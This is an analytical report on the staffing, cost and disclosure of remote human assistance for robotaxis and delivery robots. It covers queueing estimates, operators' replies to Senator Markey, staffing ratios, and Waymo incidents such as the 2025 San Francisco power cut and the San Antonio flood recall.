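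Waymo reported that in February 2026 it had roughly 70 assistants on duty while its cars drove over 4 million miles and gave over 400,000 rides a week. Keeping 70 people on duty all week takes 11,760 assistant-hours, so there were about 340 miles and 34 rides per assistant-hour.

At an assumed wage of $30 an hour, remote assistance costs about 9 cents a mile, or 88 cents a trip. Each trip takes about 1 minute 46 seconds of paid assistant time, including time spent waiting for requests. A taxi driver who earned the same wage and completed two trips an hour would cost $15 a trip.

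The true hourly cost of an assistant could be lower or higher than $30. About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines. If they earned $10 an hour, which is another assumption, the average wage would be $20, and the cost would drop to 6 cents a mile or 59 cents a trip. Payroll taxes, training, office space and supervisors would raise the cost. If these brought the original $30 an hour to $60, the cost would be 18 cents a mile or $1.76 a trip.

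Remote assistants are only part of the staff cost of a driverless fleet. *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (Wolf, Krauss and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three roles: the remote operator, who deals with one vehicle at a time; the fleet manager, who watches over the whole fleet, assigns vehicles to trips and handles emergencies; and the field operator, who works in the roadside crew. The paper cites an argument that one person can't be remote operator and fleet manager at once, because building up a picture of one vehicle's surroundings takes too much attention. In a small fleet, however, the same person may do both jobs. Waymo told Markey that its assistants are a relatively small portion of the staff who support its fleet.

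Field crews can matter a lot even when callouts are rare, because each callout takes so long. The example fleet of 3,000 robots sends 3,000 requests an hour. If 1% of those requests required a crew member for an hour, 30 crew members would be out at any time, compared with 50 remote assistants in sessions. A company that reduced its remote staff by sending crews more often could easily lose money.

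Robots can also lose revenue while they wait for help. If a car has to stop until it gets an answer, an average of 50 sessions at a time means that an average of 50 cars are stopped. If a working robotaxi brings in $30 an hour, those cars would lose $1,500 an hour, nearly as much as the $1,710 an hour that the 57 assistants earn. The loss is smaller if cars usually keep driving or solve the problem while they wait, as Waymo says its cars do. The company also has to pay for control room software and the engineers who maintain it, but that cost hardly grows with each extra robot.

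### The smallest possible crew

Keeping one desk staffed around the clock takes four to five employees, depending on their shifts. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts, three one week and four the next, for an average of 42 hours a week. Four people are just enough to staff a desk all week, with nobody to cover lunch breaks or holidays. At Tesla, a shift typically includes 7.5 hours at the desk, so if each person works five shifts a week, covering one desk takes about 4.5 people. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, gets 6 hours 55 minutes of active work from each shift and gives its assistants a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. On that schedule, one desk would need almost five people, not including cover for holidays and sickness.

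At $30 an hour, one desk staffed around the clock costs about $262,000 a year. That is less than $3 per robot in a fleet of 100,000, but about $13,000 per robot in a fleet of 20. The smaller fleet would also get slower help. If each of its 20 robots made one request an hour to a single assistant, a third of the requests would have to wait, for a minute and a half on average.

Running the robots only during working hours would lower this cost. Most of May Mobility's assistants work from 9:45 a.m. to 6 p.m., and a few start at 7:45 a.m. Covering one desk from 7:45 a.m. to 6 p.m. on weekdays would take about one and a half employees instead of five.

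Companies can also reduce the number of assistants they need by sharing them. Ten companies with 20 robots each would need ten assistants on duty if they worked separately, but about five if they pooled their requests. Ten larger companies with 300 robots each would have 70 assistants on duty if each ran its own control room with seven. A shared room would need only 57, and the robots would spend less time waiting for help.

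In *Beyond safety drivers*, Hampshire, Bao and colleagues (2020) consider how the industry might organise this sharing. If each company ran its own centre, companies could compete on safety, but they would need more remote staff in total than a centralised system would. A centralised system would resemble air traffic control, with local, regional and national centres handing vehicles over to each other as the vehicles travel. A private firm could run it under a government contract, and a private nonprofit already runs air traffic control in Canada. Either way, the cars and centres of different companies would need common technical standards to work together.

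Competing robotaxi companies may not want to share their video and maps, and an assistant who served several companies would have to learn how several kinds of robot behave. But a small delivery company could buy remote assistance from its robots' manufacturer, which may already support hundreds of other customers. The manufacturer then pays for the minimum crew, and the crew's size matters little to any one customer.

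### When many robots ask at once

Everything so far assumes that robots ask for help independently of one another. But a storm, a large public event or a traffic light failure can confuse every robot in a district for the same reason, as a power cut did to Waymo's cars in San Francisco in December 2025.

Suppose that 600 of the 3,000 robots in the illustration each start asking for help every five minutes, while the other 2,400 carry on as before. The 600 generate 7,200 requests an hour, or 120 simultaneous sessions, and the rest generate 40. The centre now has work for 160 assistants but only 57 on duty.

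At first, the queue grows by about 100 requests a minute. If every robot stops until it gets an answer, the growth eventually slows, because waiting robots don't send new requests. By then about 1,000 robots are stopped, and each request waits about 17 minutes. If the centre answers requests in the order they arrive, more than half of the stopped robots are ordinary ones that weren't involved in the original trouble. They ask for help as rarely as before, but each request now waits behind hundreds of others.

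An operator that kept reserve staff for such an event would need about 173 assistants instead of 57. At $30 an hour, having the extra 116 on duty all year would cost about $30 million, or $10,000 per robot, and they would usually have nothing to do. Staff on call at home would be cheaper, but the queue would form before many of them could log in.

Sharing assistants among cities is a better reserve. If the same 600 robots belonged to a fleet of 30,000 with 522 assistants, the average wait would settle at just over three minutes. The larger centre still couldn't fully absorb the surge, because it saves money by running with only 4% more people than it needs on average. A surge that affected several cities at once would overwhelm it just as badly.

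The operator could instead take robots off the road. Each of the 600 creates 12 times as much work as an ordinary robot, so withdrawing 550 of them would bring the load back to 50 sessions. If the operator withdrew robots evenly from the whole fleet, it would have to withdraw about 2,060. But passengers would lose the service where the trouble was, and the robots might need help to get off the road. If each of the 600 needed just one more minute of an assistant's time to park safely, all 57 assistants would be unable to help any other robots for more than ten minutes.

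The third remedy is to change the software so that robots don't need a person to confirm what they already plan to do. If that eliminated nine in ten requests from the affected robots, the load would be 52 sessions, which 57 people could barely handle. The change costs almost nothing per robot and works in every city at once. It is an improvement only if the software decides at least as well as the assistants would have, and engineers can prepare only for the kinds of surge they foresee. The operator would need reserves and withdrawals less often, but would still have to rely on them when an unforeseen surge occurs.

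Smaller bursts also require extra staff, even when the average load stays the same. Daw and colleagues give a formula for requests that arrive in batches of n, in which the variance of the number of sessions is A(n + 1)/2 instead of A. If the 50 simultaneous sessions came from batches of ten, the standard deviation would rise from 7 to about 17, and the rule would require 67 assistants instead of 57. A manager who knew only the average number of requests an hour would employ too few people.

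### When the remote person has to take control

*Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (Hickert, Li and Wu, 2021) studies a hypothetical system in which remote supervisors take control of automated cars during dangerous merges. A car joining a motorway needs this remote driving immediately, whereas a robot that has stopped safely can wait nine seconds for help.

In their model, the software calculates how far the joining car and a car already on the motorway could travel in the next 5 to 8 seconds at full acceleration. If both could reach the merging point in that time, a supervisor takes over for the whole merge and is busy for 15 to 60 seconds. If nobody is free, the car merges unsupervised, which doesn't necessarily lead to a crash because the test for danger is very cautious.

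To find how often this would happen, the researchers use Erlang's other well-known formula, which applies when callers can't wait. With k supervisors and an average load of A, the share of requests that nobody answers is

(Aᵏ/k!) ÷ (1 + A + A²/2! + … + Aᵏ/k!).

With the load of 50 from the earlier illustration, a staff of 57 would leave about 4% of requests unanswered. Reducing that to one in a thousand would take 71 people, and one in a million would take 87. If each session took the same time, a fleet whose robots could never wait would therefore need a quarter to a half more staff than one whose robots could. The extra staff would add a real cost, but far less than giving every robot its own supervisor. They would not ensure that a person can understand the scene and react in time.

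Hickert and colleagues then let the automated cars help each other. An automated car already on the motorway can slow down to make a gap, which also holds back the human drivers behind it. With five such cars on their simplified circular road, the chance that a given human-driven car makes supervision necessary falls by 22%. If human drivers tend to bunch up behind the automated cars, it falls by 44% with five automated cars and by 68% with fifteen.

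As automated cars become more common, more of them have to merge, but more are also there to make room. The number of supervisors needed rises with the share of automated cars if the cars don't communicate, but tends to fall if they cooperate, and each supervisor can then cover more cars. The analysis assumes a single lane, free-flowing traffic and automated cars that can always make room in time, so the exact savings may not hold on a real motorway. Cars can still reduce requests for help without learning about rare situations, by arranging the traffic so that the difficult situation doesn't arise.

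If a remote person drives for the entire journey, the savings are much smaller. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) models trucks with no driver on board and a remote driver for each trip. One driver can serve several trucks only because the trucks stand still between trips. In one scenario, 125 remote drivers replaced 250 truck drivers, and the day's work took 598 minutes instead of 560. With six remote drivers for every ten trucks, labour costs fell by 40%. Two trucks per remote driver is far fewer than Waymo's 43 cars per assistant, though both kinds of company can call their staff remote operators.

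### Estimates for whole cities

Daw and colleagues and Hampshire and colleagues, two teams that share several members, both estimated how many remote staff American cities would need if driverless cars became widespread. Both assumed an unusual form of help, in which a car's software would predict that it was about to need assistance. Each difficult moment would create several tasks, because the centre would simulate different ways the scene might develop and have a different person respond to each. The car would then have a suitable answer ready by the time it arrived.

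This is why Daw and colleagues modeled batches. They treated work like water in a reservoir, whose level jumps when a batch arrives and falls as people finish their tasks. They assumed that each task took one minute and that the chance of finding everyone busy should be at most one in a thousand. They took the number of difficult moments from the disengagement reports that companies filed in California for 2018, in which Waymo's test cars averaged one disengagement every 11,154 miles and Cruise's one every 5,205.

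A fleet of 1,000 driverless taxis needed at most 1,000 remote staff, even when each difficult moment created 500 tasks. To cover all the traffic in the New York area at its busiest hour, the centre needed 27.1 people for each task in a batch. Batches of 100 therefore required 2,710 people for 9.3 million vehicles, or about one person for every 3,400 vehicles. Minneapolis had less than half the mileage of Los Angeles but needed more than half as many people, because a smaller centre has to keep proportionally more staff in reserve.

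Hampshire and colleagues assumed that a tenth of cars were driverless, that each disengaged once every 11,000 miles, and that each disengagement took one person ten minutes. Under these assumptions, the New York area would need 103 remote staff at peak times, or 122 if requests were heavily clustered in time. In Phoenix, the same clustering raised the number from 43 to 54, a proportionally larger increase. They concluded that one remote person could cover about 200 million miles of driving a year, as much as 14,840 average Americans drive. They called their staffing estimates a lower bound because several people might work on the same problem.

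Waymo's 2026 figures come to only about 3 million miles a year for each assistant on duty. The main reason for the gap is probably that a disengagement is a different event from a request for help. A disengagement means that automated driving stopped in a test car, usually because a safety driver took over. A car that asks a remote assistant about some cones and then drives on hasn't disengaged. Waymo's cars average about 8 miles an hour, including time parked, so a car that sent one request an hour, as in the illustration, would ask about once every 8 miles. That is more than a thousand times the rate assumed in the papers. Their mathematics still applies, but using it to predict a robotaxi company's costs requires the company's actual request rate.

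## What operators have disclosed about how often robots ask for help

None of the main American operators publishes how often its vehicles ask for help. A US senator asked seven of them in 2026, and none provided the figure. Outsiders have to rely on staffing figures, a few remarks about trends, and reports of cars that got stuck. This evidence shows that one remote assistant can serve dozens of robotaxis, but not how fast the need for help is falling or whether it will level off.

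### Senator Markey's investigation

On 3 February 2026, Senator Markey sent 14 questions about remote staff to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. In one, he asked how often their vehicles used remote assistance, for example per mile or per trip, and in what share of sessions the remote worker's input changed the vehicle's driving plan. The companies replied between 17 February and 26 March. None gave either number, though most described their training, drug testing and cybersecurity at length.

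The companies gave different reasons for withholding the figures. Waymo told Markey that they were trade secrets that would reveal its engineering progress and growth plans to competitors. Tesla also cited trade secrets, and skipped the question in an otherwise point-by-point reply. Nuro thought that disclosing the details could create security vulnerabilities or compromise privacy. Aurora wrote only that the frequency varies and that the company has the right procedures in place. May Mobility said that the numbers could mislead because its rate keeps changing as its technology improves and companies have no standard way to measure it. Zoox and Motional gave neither a rate nor a specific reason for withholding it.

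May Mobility has a point about comparisons, because it refers to sessions that its own team initiates, while Waymo refers to requests that its cars send. A company that counted only the requests its staff answered would also look more autonomous than one that counted them all. But a company can publish its definition along with its figure, and it can show its own trend without a common standard. Waymo's worry is also reasonable up to a point. A rival could use current request rates for each city to work out where Waymo's software performs poorly, but a national average from a year ago would reveal much less.

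Markey accused the industry of "a stunning lack of transparency". In his office's report, he argued that companies' claims about autonomy are weaker if their cars often need human guidance, even if nobody drives them remotely. He was most critical of Tesla, whose remote staff can drive its cars. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, told Wired that companies keep quiet because the figures would show "how not-capable these systems really are", according to Futurism's *Tesla Admits Its Robotaxis Are Being Driven Remotely*. She may be right, but the companies' silence is weak evidence of that. A company whose cars ask for help out of caution might also withhold its figures for fear of bad headlines, although a company with a very low rate would have good reason to publish it.

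Markey's report also criticised Waymo for using assistants in the Philippines, who hold local driving licences instead of American ones. None of the other six companies has overseas assistants. The median one-way delay between a Waymo car and an assistance centre is 250 milliseconds for overseas centres and 150 for American ones. The report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but notes that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance. Tesla, the only one of the seven that allows remote driving, did not disclose its delay.

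According to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*, Markey has asked the federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), to investigate, and is working on legislation. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) reports that NHTSA began collecting comments in July 2026 for new guidance on automated vehicles, including remote assistance. Guidance could eventually give companies a common way to count requests for help, but it would not by itself make them publish the results.

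### What Waymo revealed

Waymo gave the most useful answer, reporting about 70 assistants on duty for some 3,000 cars. It had kept its staffing numbers confidential until that week, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo just revealed a crucial statistic for scaling its technology*. The assistants work from four centres, in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines. The 70 include an American team that responds to collisions, talks to police and arranges towing, so not all of them spend their shifts handling requests from cars for help with driving.

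These figures allow only a rough guess at the request rate. Waymo's cars drive about 340 miles for each hour that an assistant is on duty. If each assistant handled 40 requests an hour, the cars would request help about once every 8.5 miles. If each handled four an hour and otherwise waited, the cars would request help once every 85 miles. Waymo says an interaction typically lasts only seconds, so either rate is possible. The true rate could be even higher, because a request that a car resolves before anyone opens it takes none of an assistant's time.

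Waymo says it has "materially reduced" requests per mile, but it gave no starting figure, dates or percentage. The phrase could describe a fall from one request every 5 miles to one every 10, or to one every 500. In 2025, Waymo hired the certification company TÜV SÜD to audit its remote assistance. The auditors looked at training and safety practices, and at whether the work was assistance rather than driving. Waymo does not mention any check on the request rate, though an auditor could confirm a trend without revealing the underlying numbers to competitors.

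Because Waymo's cars settle most of their own questions, the number of requests is a poor guide to how much they need people. The cars may also settle some of those questions incorrectly. Suppose a fleet sends 100 requests and the cars settle 80 before a person answers. Of the 20 answers that arrive in time, perhaps 15 confirm what the car already planned to do, so people change the outcome five times. A journalist could accurately report 100 requests, 20 answers or five changes of plan, and each figure would give readers a very different idea of how autonomous the cars are. Waymo did not disclose its actual figures for any of these measures.

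### Why 43 cars per assistant is not a measure of autonomy

Dividing 3,000 cars by 70 assistants gives about 43, and some commentators have treated this figure as proof that the cars drive themselves. The AV Market Strategist, a newsletter quoted by Human Progress, concluded that the system handles the vast majority of driving situations "without requesting human input". Futurism's *Here's How Many Remote Operators Waymo Has Per Self-Driving Taxi* described the ratio as supporting Waymo's claims, but noted that nobody outside the company knew how often assistants step in.

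The ratio rules out the suspicion that people are secretly driving the cars remotely, because seventy people couldn't drive that many cars. It doesn't show how often the cars ask for help, because the number of assistants needed also depends on how long each answer takes. For example, two fleets could each have 43 cars per assistant. In the first, each car asks for help every ten minutes, and each answer takes ten seconds. In the second, each car asks once every five hours, and each answer takes five minutes. An assistant in either fleet would be busy for 43 minutes of every hour, although cars in the first ask 30 times as often.

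Requests to check the cabin also add to the assistants' work. If Waymo installed a better cabin camera, it might need fewer assistants without its cars becoming any better at driving.

The 3,000 cars are also not all on the road at once, because some are charging, being cleaned or waiting for repairs. Waymo doesn't disclose how many are in service at a given moment, but its weekly mileage allows an estimate. If cars in service average 16 mph, which is an assumption, about 1,500 are on the road at a typical moment. That makes 21 cars in service per assistant, half the figure commentators quoted.

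### What remote staff at each company may do

The number of robots per assistant is also hard to compare between companies because the assistants do different jobs. The table summarises what the seven companies told Markey.

| Company | What remote staff may do | Can they drive the vehicle? |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answer questions, check the cabin, suggest paths | No, apart from a 2 mph tool for leaving a fast lane, unused outside training as of February 2026 |
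| Tesla | Give advice, change the path or destination, nudge the car forwards or backwards, lock doors, reboot systems | Yes, as a last resort, at up to 10 mph |
| Zoox | Assess the scene, suggest a path | No |
| Aurora | Give its trucks information or advice | No |
| May Mobility | Suggest driving choices, or approve ones that the vehicle proposes outside its pre-approved behaviour | No |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input in unusual situations | No |
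| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest another path, direct it to move or stop at an emergency scene | No |

Tesla's staff have the most power over the vehicle. They also talk to passengers, who can request help themselves, so a count of all Tesla's requests would mix driving problems with customer service. May Mobility's vehicles need approval for some plans they have made themselves. The company could reduce these requests by approving a wider range of behaviour in advance, even if the vehicles' plans got no better.

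Zoox monitors how busy its assistants are and can take robotaxis out of service if the assistants have too much to do. A steady ratio at Zoox could therefore mean that the cars need less help or that fewer of them are working.

Motional gave the only figures that show a change over time. In 2022, about 90% of its remote interactions were about unusual stationary obstacles. By March 2026, after improvements to how its cars change lanes and avoid obstacles, that share had fallen to about 6%.

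That is good evidence that software can take over a whole category of work from people, but it doesn't show how the total number of requests changed. Suppose Motional's cars made 100 requests per thousand miles in 2022, 90 of them about obstacles. If the other requests stayed at ten, a 6% share for obstacles would mean that the total had fallen to fewer than 11. If the total stayed at 100, other requests must have risen to 94, perhaps because the cars had started driving in harder places. Requests about obstacles fell by more than nine tenths in both cases, but the fleet's overall need for people could have fallen by almost as much or not at all.

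### Help from people on the street

The number of robots per assistant also leaves out people who help robots in person. Waymo's cars can't drive with a door open, and passengers sometimes leave one open. Tow truck drivers who find work through an app called Honk can earn more than $20 for closing a Waymo door, according to Jalopnik's *Waymo's Driverless Robotaxis Still Need A Lot Of Human Assistance*, which draws on Washington Post reporting. At the $30 an hour assumed earlier for assistants, $20 would pay for 40 minutes of remote help.

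One towing operator said his crews could spend ten minutes to an hour looking for a car because Waymo doesn't share its exact location. Waymo offered $60 to $80 to tow cars that ran out of charge before reaching a charging station. Towing companies have to use a flatbed truck for this, which normally costs much more.

No staffing ratio includes the free help that robots get from passers-by and emergency workers. A Waymo car with an open door can play a message asking anyone nearby to close it. Waymo also told the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates passenger services, that emergency workers had moved two of its cars by hand during the December 2025 power cut in San Francisco.

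Waymo says that door problems are rare, but it hasn't published a count. Self-closing doors, which Jalopnik suggests future Waymo cars may have, would solve these problems, but better driving software wouldn't. A flat battery or a damaged wheel will still need someone on site, so physical help might outlast remote help.

Companies can also substitute remote help for on-site help, or the reverse. Tesla justifies remote driving partly as a way to move a badly placed car without waiting for a field worker or an emergency crew. This gives its remote staff more work but saves trips to the car. A company that banned remote driving might have more robots per remote assistant and still use more human time in total, because crews would have to travel to every car that remote advice couldn't free.

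### Robots per assistant over time

Cruise came closest to answering Markey's question, with figures it gave more than two years before he asked. In November 2023, The New York Times reported that the company had 1.5 operations workers for every vehicle, and that the workers intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Kyle Vogt, then its chief executive, replied that the mileage figure was how often the cars opened a help session, that the cars resolved many sessions before a person looked, and that they were receiving help 2% to 4% of the time. Cruise told CNBC that a car asked for help every four to five miles, and that it had one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars.

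The number of vehicles per worker depends heavily on which workers a company counts. Cruise had fewer than one vehicle per operations worker but up to 20 per remote assistant.

Chinese regulators long required about one remote safety operator for every three vehicles because of concerns about traffic safety and the jobs of millions of taxi drivers, according to a passage from the newsletter AV Market Strategist reproduced by Human Progress. Regulators later loosened the requirement. Pony.ai, a Chinese robotaxi company, said on its first-quarter 2025 earnings call that it had reached 20 vehicles per remote operator and was aiming for 30 by the end of the year.

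| Date | Operator | Robots per assistant | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rules loosened | Chinese operators | About 3 | The fewest remote safety operators that regulators allowed |
| 2023 | Cruise | 15 to 20 | Driverless cars per remote assistant |
| Early 2025 | Pony.ai | 20 | Vehicles per remote operator |
| End of 2025 | Pony.ai | 30 | A target, not a reported result |
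| February 2026 | Waymo | 43 | The whole fleet, divided by all assistants on duty |
| August 2026 | Waymo | Unknown | Nearly 4,000 cars, with no new staffing figure |

The numbers rise steadily, but they come from different companies with different definitions. If Cruise counted only cars in service, the fairest comparison for its 15 to 20 cars per assistant is the estimate of 21 working cars per assistant at Waymo. On that basis, Waymo's ratio in 2026 was only slightly higher than Cruise's in 2023. Waymo's cars could still need much less help than Cruise's did, because Waymo might keep more assistants in reserve, answer faster or give assistants extra duties.

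Since releasing its figures, Waymo had grown to nearly 4,000 cars and about 500,000 paid trips a week by August 2026, according to a New York Times article reprinted as The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). If it still had 70 assistants on duty, there would be 57 cars for each. If its staff had grown in step with its fleet, there would be 93 assistants and still 43 cars for each. A Waymo spokesperson told the newspaper that the rate of edge cases was falling as the company expanded, but again gave no figure. The number of cars is also approximate, because Waymo doesn't disclose exact fleet sizes or the number of vehicles in service, as Herger (2026) notes in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*.

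The number of robots per assistant can rise because rules loosen as well as because software improves, so a rise alone isn't good evidence that robots need less help. When Chinese regulators stopped requiring one operator for every three vehicles, companies could cut staff immediately, even if the cars asked for help as often as before. Some companies may have needed far fewer operators than the rule required all along. In that case, the jump from three vehicles per operator to 20 mainly reflects how strict the old rule was.

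A company can also get the same result by serving easier places. Suppose half of a fleet's miles are downtown, where its cars make ten requests per hundred miles, and half are in suburbs, where they make two. The average is six. If the company stops serving downtown, the average drops to two, and each assistant can cover three times as many miles with the same software. Waymo briefly did something like this in 2026, when it took its cars off highways while it worked to fix their trouble with freeway construction zones. Any requests from those zones would have stopped at once, before Waymo had fixed the problem.

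However, Waymo expanded from six cities in February to 13 metropolitan areas by September. New cities probably bring more unfamiliar situations, so Waymo could be improving more than its average request rate suggests. Franklin Trujillo, who leads Waymo's expansion, told the Times that software developed in one place increasingly works in the next without local retraining. If so, new cities should add fewer requests than earlier ones did. Waymo could show this by publishing request data from each new city's first few months.

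### What California's regulators collect

California requires more data from robotaxi companies than Markey obtained, but the required data cover stuck cars, not requests for help. In November 2024, CPUC (2024) adopted rules that require operators to report when a vehicle gets stuck and to file detailed reports on incidents during trips, including those without a collision (Transportation Today, *California updates reporting requirements for autonomous vehicles*). The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) also requires reports of immobilised vehicles under its 2026 rules.

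These reports include only cases where help arrived late or didn't work. If a car requests help with some cones, gets an answer in five seconds and drives on, the reports omit it. A company could therefore report very few stuck cars either because its software is excellent or because it employs plenty of attentive assistants.

At a CPUC hearing in January 2026, Waymo declined to say how many of its cars had stalled during the power cut, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It has since emerged that nearly 1,600 cars froze for at least two minutes. Tesla (2026) told the commission that Waymo had conceded that requests exceeded what its remote staff could handle. Tesla is a competitor, and its boast that its own cars kept running in San Francisco that day means little, because they had human drivers. But Waymo's concession is useful.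 The surge came partly from Waymo's decision to have its cars ask for confirmation at junctions during a blackout, and it could not have been predicted from the ratio of cars to assistants on an ordinary day.

Waymo also argued in its filing that without an expert review of each stoppage, nobody can be certain in every case that a stopped car needed the assistant in order to proceed, because the car might have worked out what to do a moment later. That is true, but experts could review a random sample of 1,000 sessions and estimate the share in which help was necessary to within about three percentage points.

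The CPUC doesn't seem about to ask operators for their remote assistance rates. *Track 1A Decision* (Baker, 2026), a commissioner's proposal that the commission could vote on from 8 October, covers exemptions, permits, airports and vehicles built without driver controls, but its list of issues doesn't include remote assistance rates.

### The figures that would decide the matter

To tell whether remote help is becoming unnecessary, an outsider would need the number of help requests per mile, broken down by type, city and months since the service launched there.

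If operators reported each type of request separately, readers could pick out the requests about scenes the car couldn't interpret, which are the ones relevant to whether edge cases run out. With separate figures for each city, readers wouldn't mistake a move into easier or harder places for a change in the software.

The figures for each type should also include the share of requests in which the person changed the outcome. Companies could estimate this by recording what the car planned to do when it asked and comparing it with the assistant's answer. Waymo could also let assistants finish answering some of the questions its cars have already settled, and see how often they disagree with what the car did. Experts would have to judge who was right, because a person who overrules a car may be mistaken, as one was when a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus.

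To interpret these figures, readers would also need counts of stuck cars, crashes and visits by field crews. If a company's request rate fell only because its cars had a higher threshold for requesting help, some of the resulting problems would probably show up in those counts.

The places a company has served longest would be the most informative. If requests about confusing scenes stopped falling there after several years on the same streets, and assistants still changed the outcome just as often, the need for people would seem likely to last. If requests kept falling, it would then be useful to check whether each new city started with a lower rate of requests than the last.

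## Incidents in which rare situations defeated the robot, the assistant or both

Robotaxi companies keep secret how often their cars request help, but details of some failures are public. The best-documented failures from 2025 and 2026 involve Waymo. During a San Francisco power cut, too many cars requested help at once. In Texas, Arizona and California, cars drove into floodwater or closed freeway lanes when they should have stopped. In Austin, a car stopped for a school bus and sent a reasonable query to its remote assistant, who gave the wrong answer.

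### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a power failure put out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can cross a junction with dead lights by treating it as a four-way stop, and they did so more than 7,000 times that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But they sometimes sent a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo had added this check as a precaution early in its deployment, and it had worked well enough in smaller outages.

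A car that has requested confirmation waits until somebody answers. Answers come quickly when one set of traffic lights fails and only a few cars send requests, but if the lights fail across a whole district, hundreds of cars may request the same confirmation within an hour.

In a filing to the CPUC, Waymo (2026) described how the backlog formed. The first lights failed at about noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 3 p.m., Waymo began to bring cars back to the depot because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose far above their usual volume and answers slowed. Some cars sat at dark junctions and added to the traffic jams. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its service and stepped up efforts to park or recall the cars.

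Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. A New York Times article reprinted in The Star reported this as nearly 1,600 frozen cars, almost twice as many as were there. After over 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in the other cases, of which there were fewer than 64. Waymo said the total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Axios reported that Waymo had earlier told the commission that stalled cars obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances".

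The backlog probably depended more on the timing of the requests than on their number, as in the earlier surge calculation. Suppose the cars made all 7,000 crossings of dark junctions in the six hours before the suspension, asked for help with every one, and each request took an assistant one minute. That would have kept about 19 assistants busy, and Waymo had about 70 on duty two months later. But if half the crossings fell within a single hour, they would have kept about 58 assistants busy during that hour, on top of the requests from every other city.

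In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith speculated about further causes. He has seen companies mismanage requests when there are more than their staff can handle, so that delays grow beyond what the staff shortage alone would cause. Some robotaxis were also blocking others, and a centre that treats each car separately may spend time on one that can't move until the car in front does.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dead traffic lights, and a way to mark a region as blacked out so that cars there need to ask for help less often. It did not tell the commission how much less often, and only another outage of similar size would fully test the changes.

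Waymo's own rule caused most of the requests for help that evening, since the cars could usually cross without advice. The backlog is therefore weak evidence that robots will always need people to interpret the road. Waymo could remove most of these requests by changing its software, and says it has begun to.

The power cut also shows why remote assistants, however many there are, are not enough in a disaster that could cut them off from the cars. Smith noted that the cars could not have received any help if the outage had also taken down the wireless networks. Philip Koopman told Reuters that regulators should now demand proof that robotaxis can cope with an earthquake, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

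In Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*, Koopman called the backlog an "operational management failure". On that view, Waymo needed someone to notice the surge and withdraw cars sooner. Waymo told the CPUC that it has incident managers on duty around the clock and more than 100 specialists available to support them. Their work grows with the number of emergencies and cities, and much less with the number of cars, so Waymo might keep them long after its cars have stopped sending requests for help with traffic lights.

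### The crowds of 4 July 2026

Waymo's cars got stuck in San Francisco again on 4 July 2026, when more than 100,000 people came to the waterfront for a fireworks show. The cars blocked junctions, and some drivers waited behind them for more than three hours, according to a New York Times report in The Star. Reports of stalled cars reached the city's emergency centre more than two hours before the show began. Several of the cars had run out of battery power, and tow trucks couldn't get to them through the traffic.

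There is no good evidence that remote assistance contributed. Waymo blamed "a number of factors" without naming them, and the officials and experts in the article don't mention a backlog of requests or a wrong answer from an assistant. Some cars may have requested help and waited, as in December. But an assistant can't recharge a battery or clear a path for a tow truck, so a larger remote staff would not have helped the cars that needed either.

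At least two cars drove over exploding fireworks, and one of the cars caught fire. Rose Peterson, a passenger in the other, said a man ran into the road and lit a firework in front of the car, which drove over it. Her car kept going until it stalled at another junction. Nothing in her account suggests that the car requested remote help.

Waymo had prepared for the evening by sending an employee to the emergency centre, limiting where passengers could order a car, and assembling a team that could take manual control of stuck vehicles. Matthew Raifman, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, said the failures were foreseeable because big cities hold events like this all the time. The obvious remedies are to keep more cars out of the area and to charge the others beforehand. The incident is a reason to keep field crews and people who plan for events, at least for now, but it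 provides very little evidence about remote assistants.

### Cars that drove into floodwater and construction zones

A remote assistant can help only if the car requests help in time, and the software that decides whether to request it may be misjudging the situation. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. Navarro and Clayton (2026) reported in *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* that the flood swept the car into Salado Creek. Nobody was hurt.

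According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which reproduces Waymo's own filing, the car detected that the flood might be impassable, slowed down and drove on. The defect was that on faster roads the software might slow for such a flood without stopping. Stopping in a fast lane is also dangerous, which may be why the software only slowed the car, though Waymo doesn't say so.

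Waymo doesn't mention a request for help in the filing. A request would have helped only if the car had also stopped, because a car at 40 mph covers almost 600 feet in the ten seconds an assistant might take to look at the scene and answer. The flood incident is therefore evidence against relying on people to catch the software's mistakes.

On the day of the incident, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive if there was a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. The restrictions don't rely on the car to decide whether to enter floodwater, but a person or system has to monitor the weather in each city. They only kept cars away from likely floods, and Waymo was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the recall in May. NHTSA asked it to describe that remedy once it existed.

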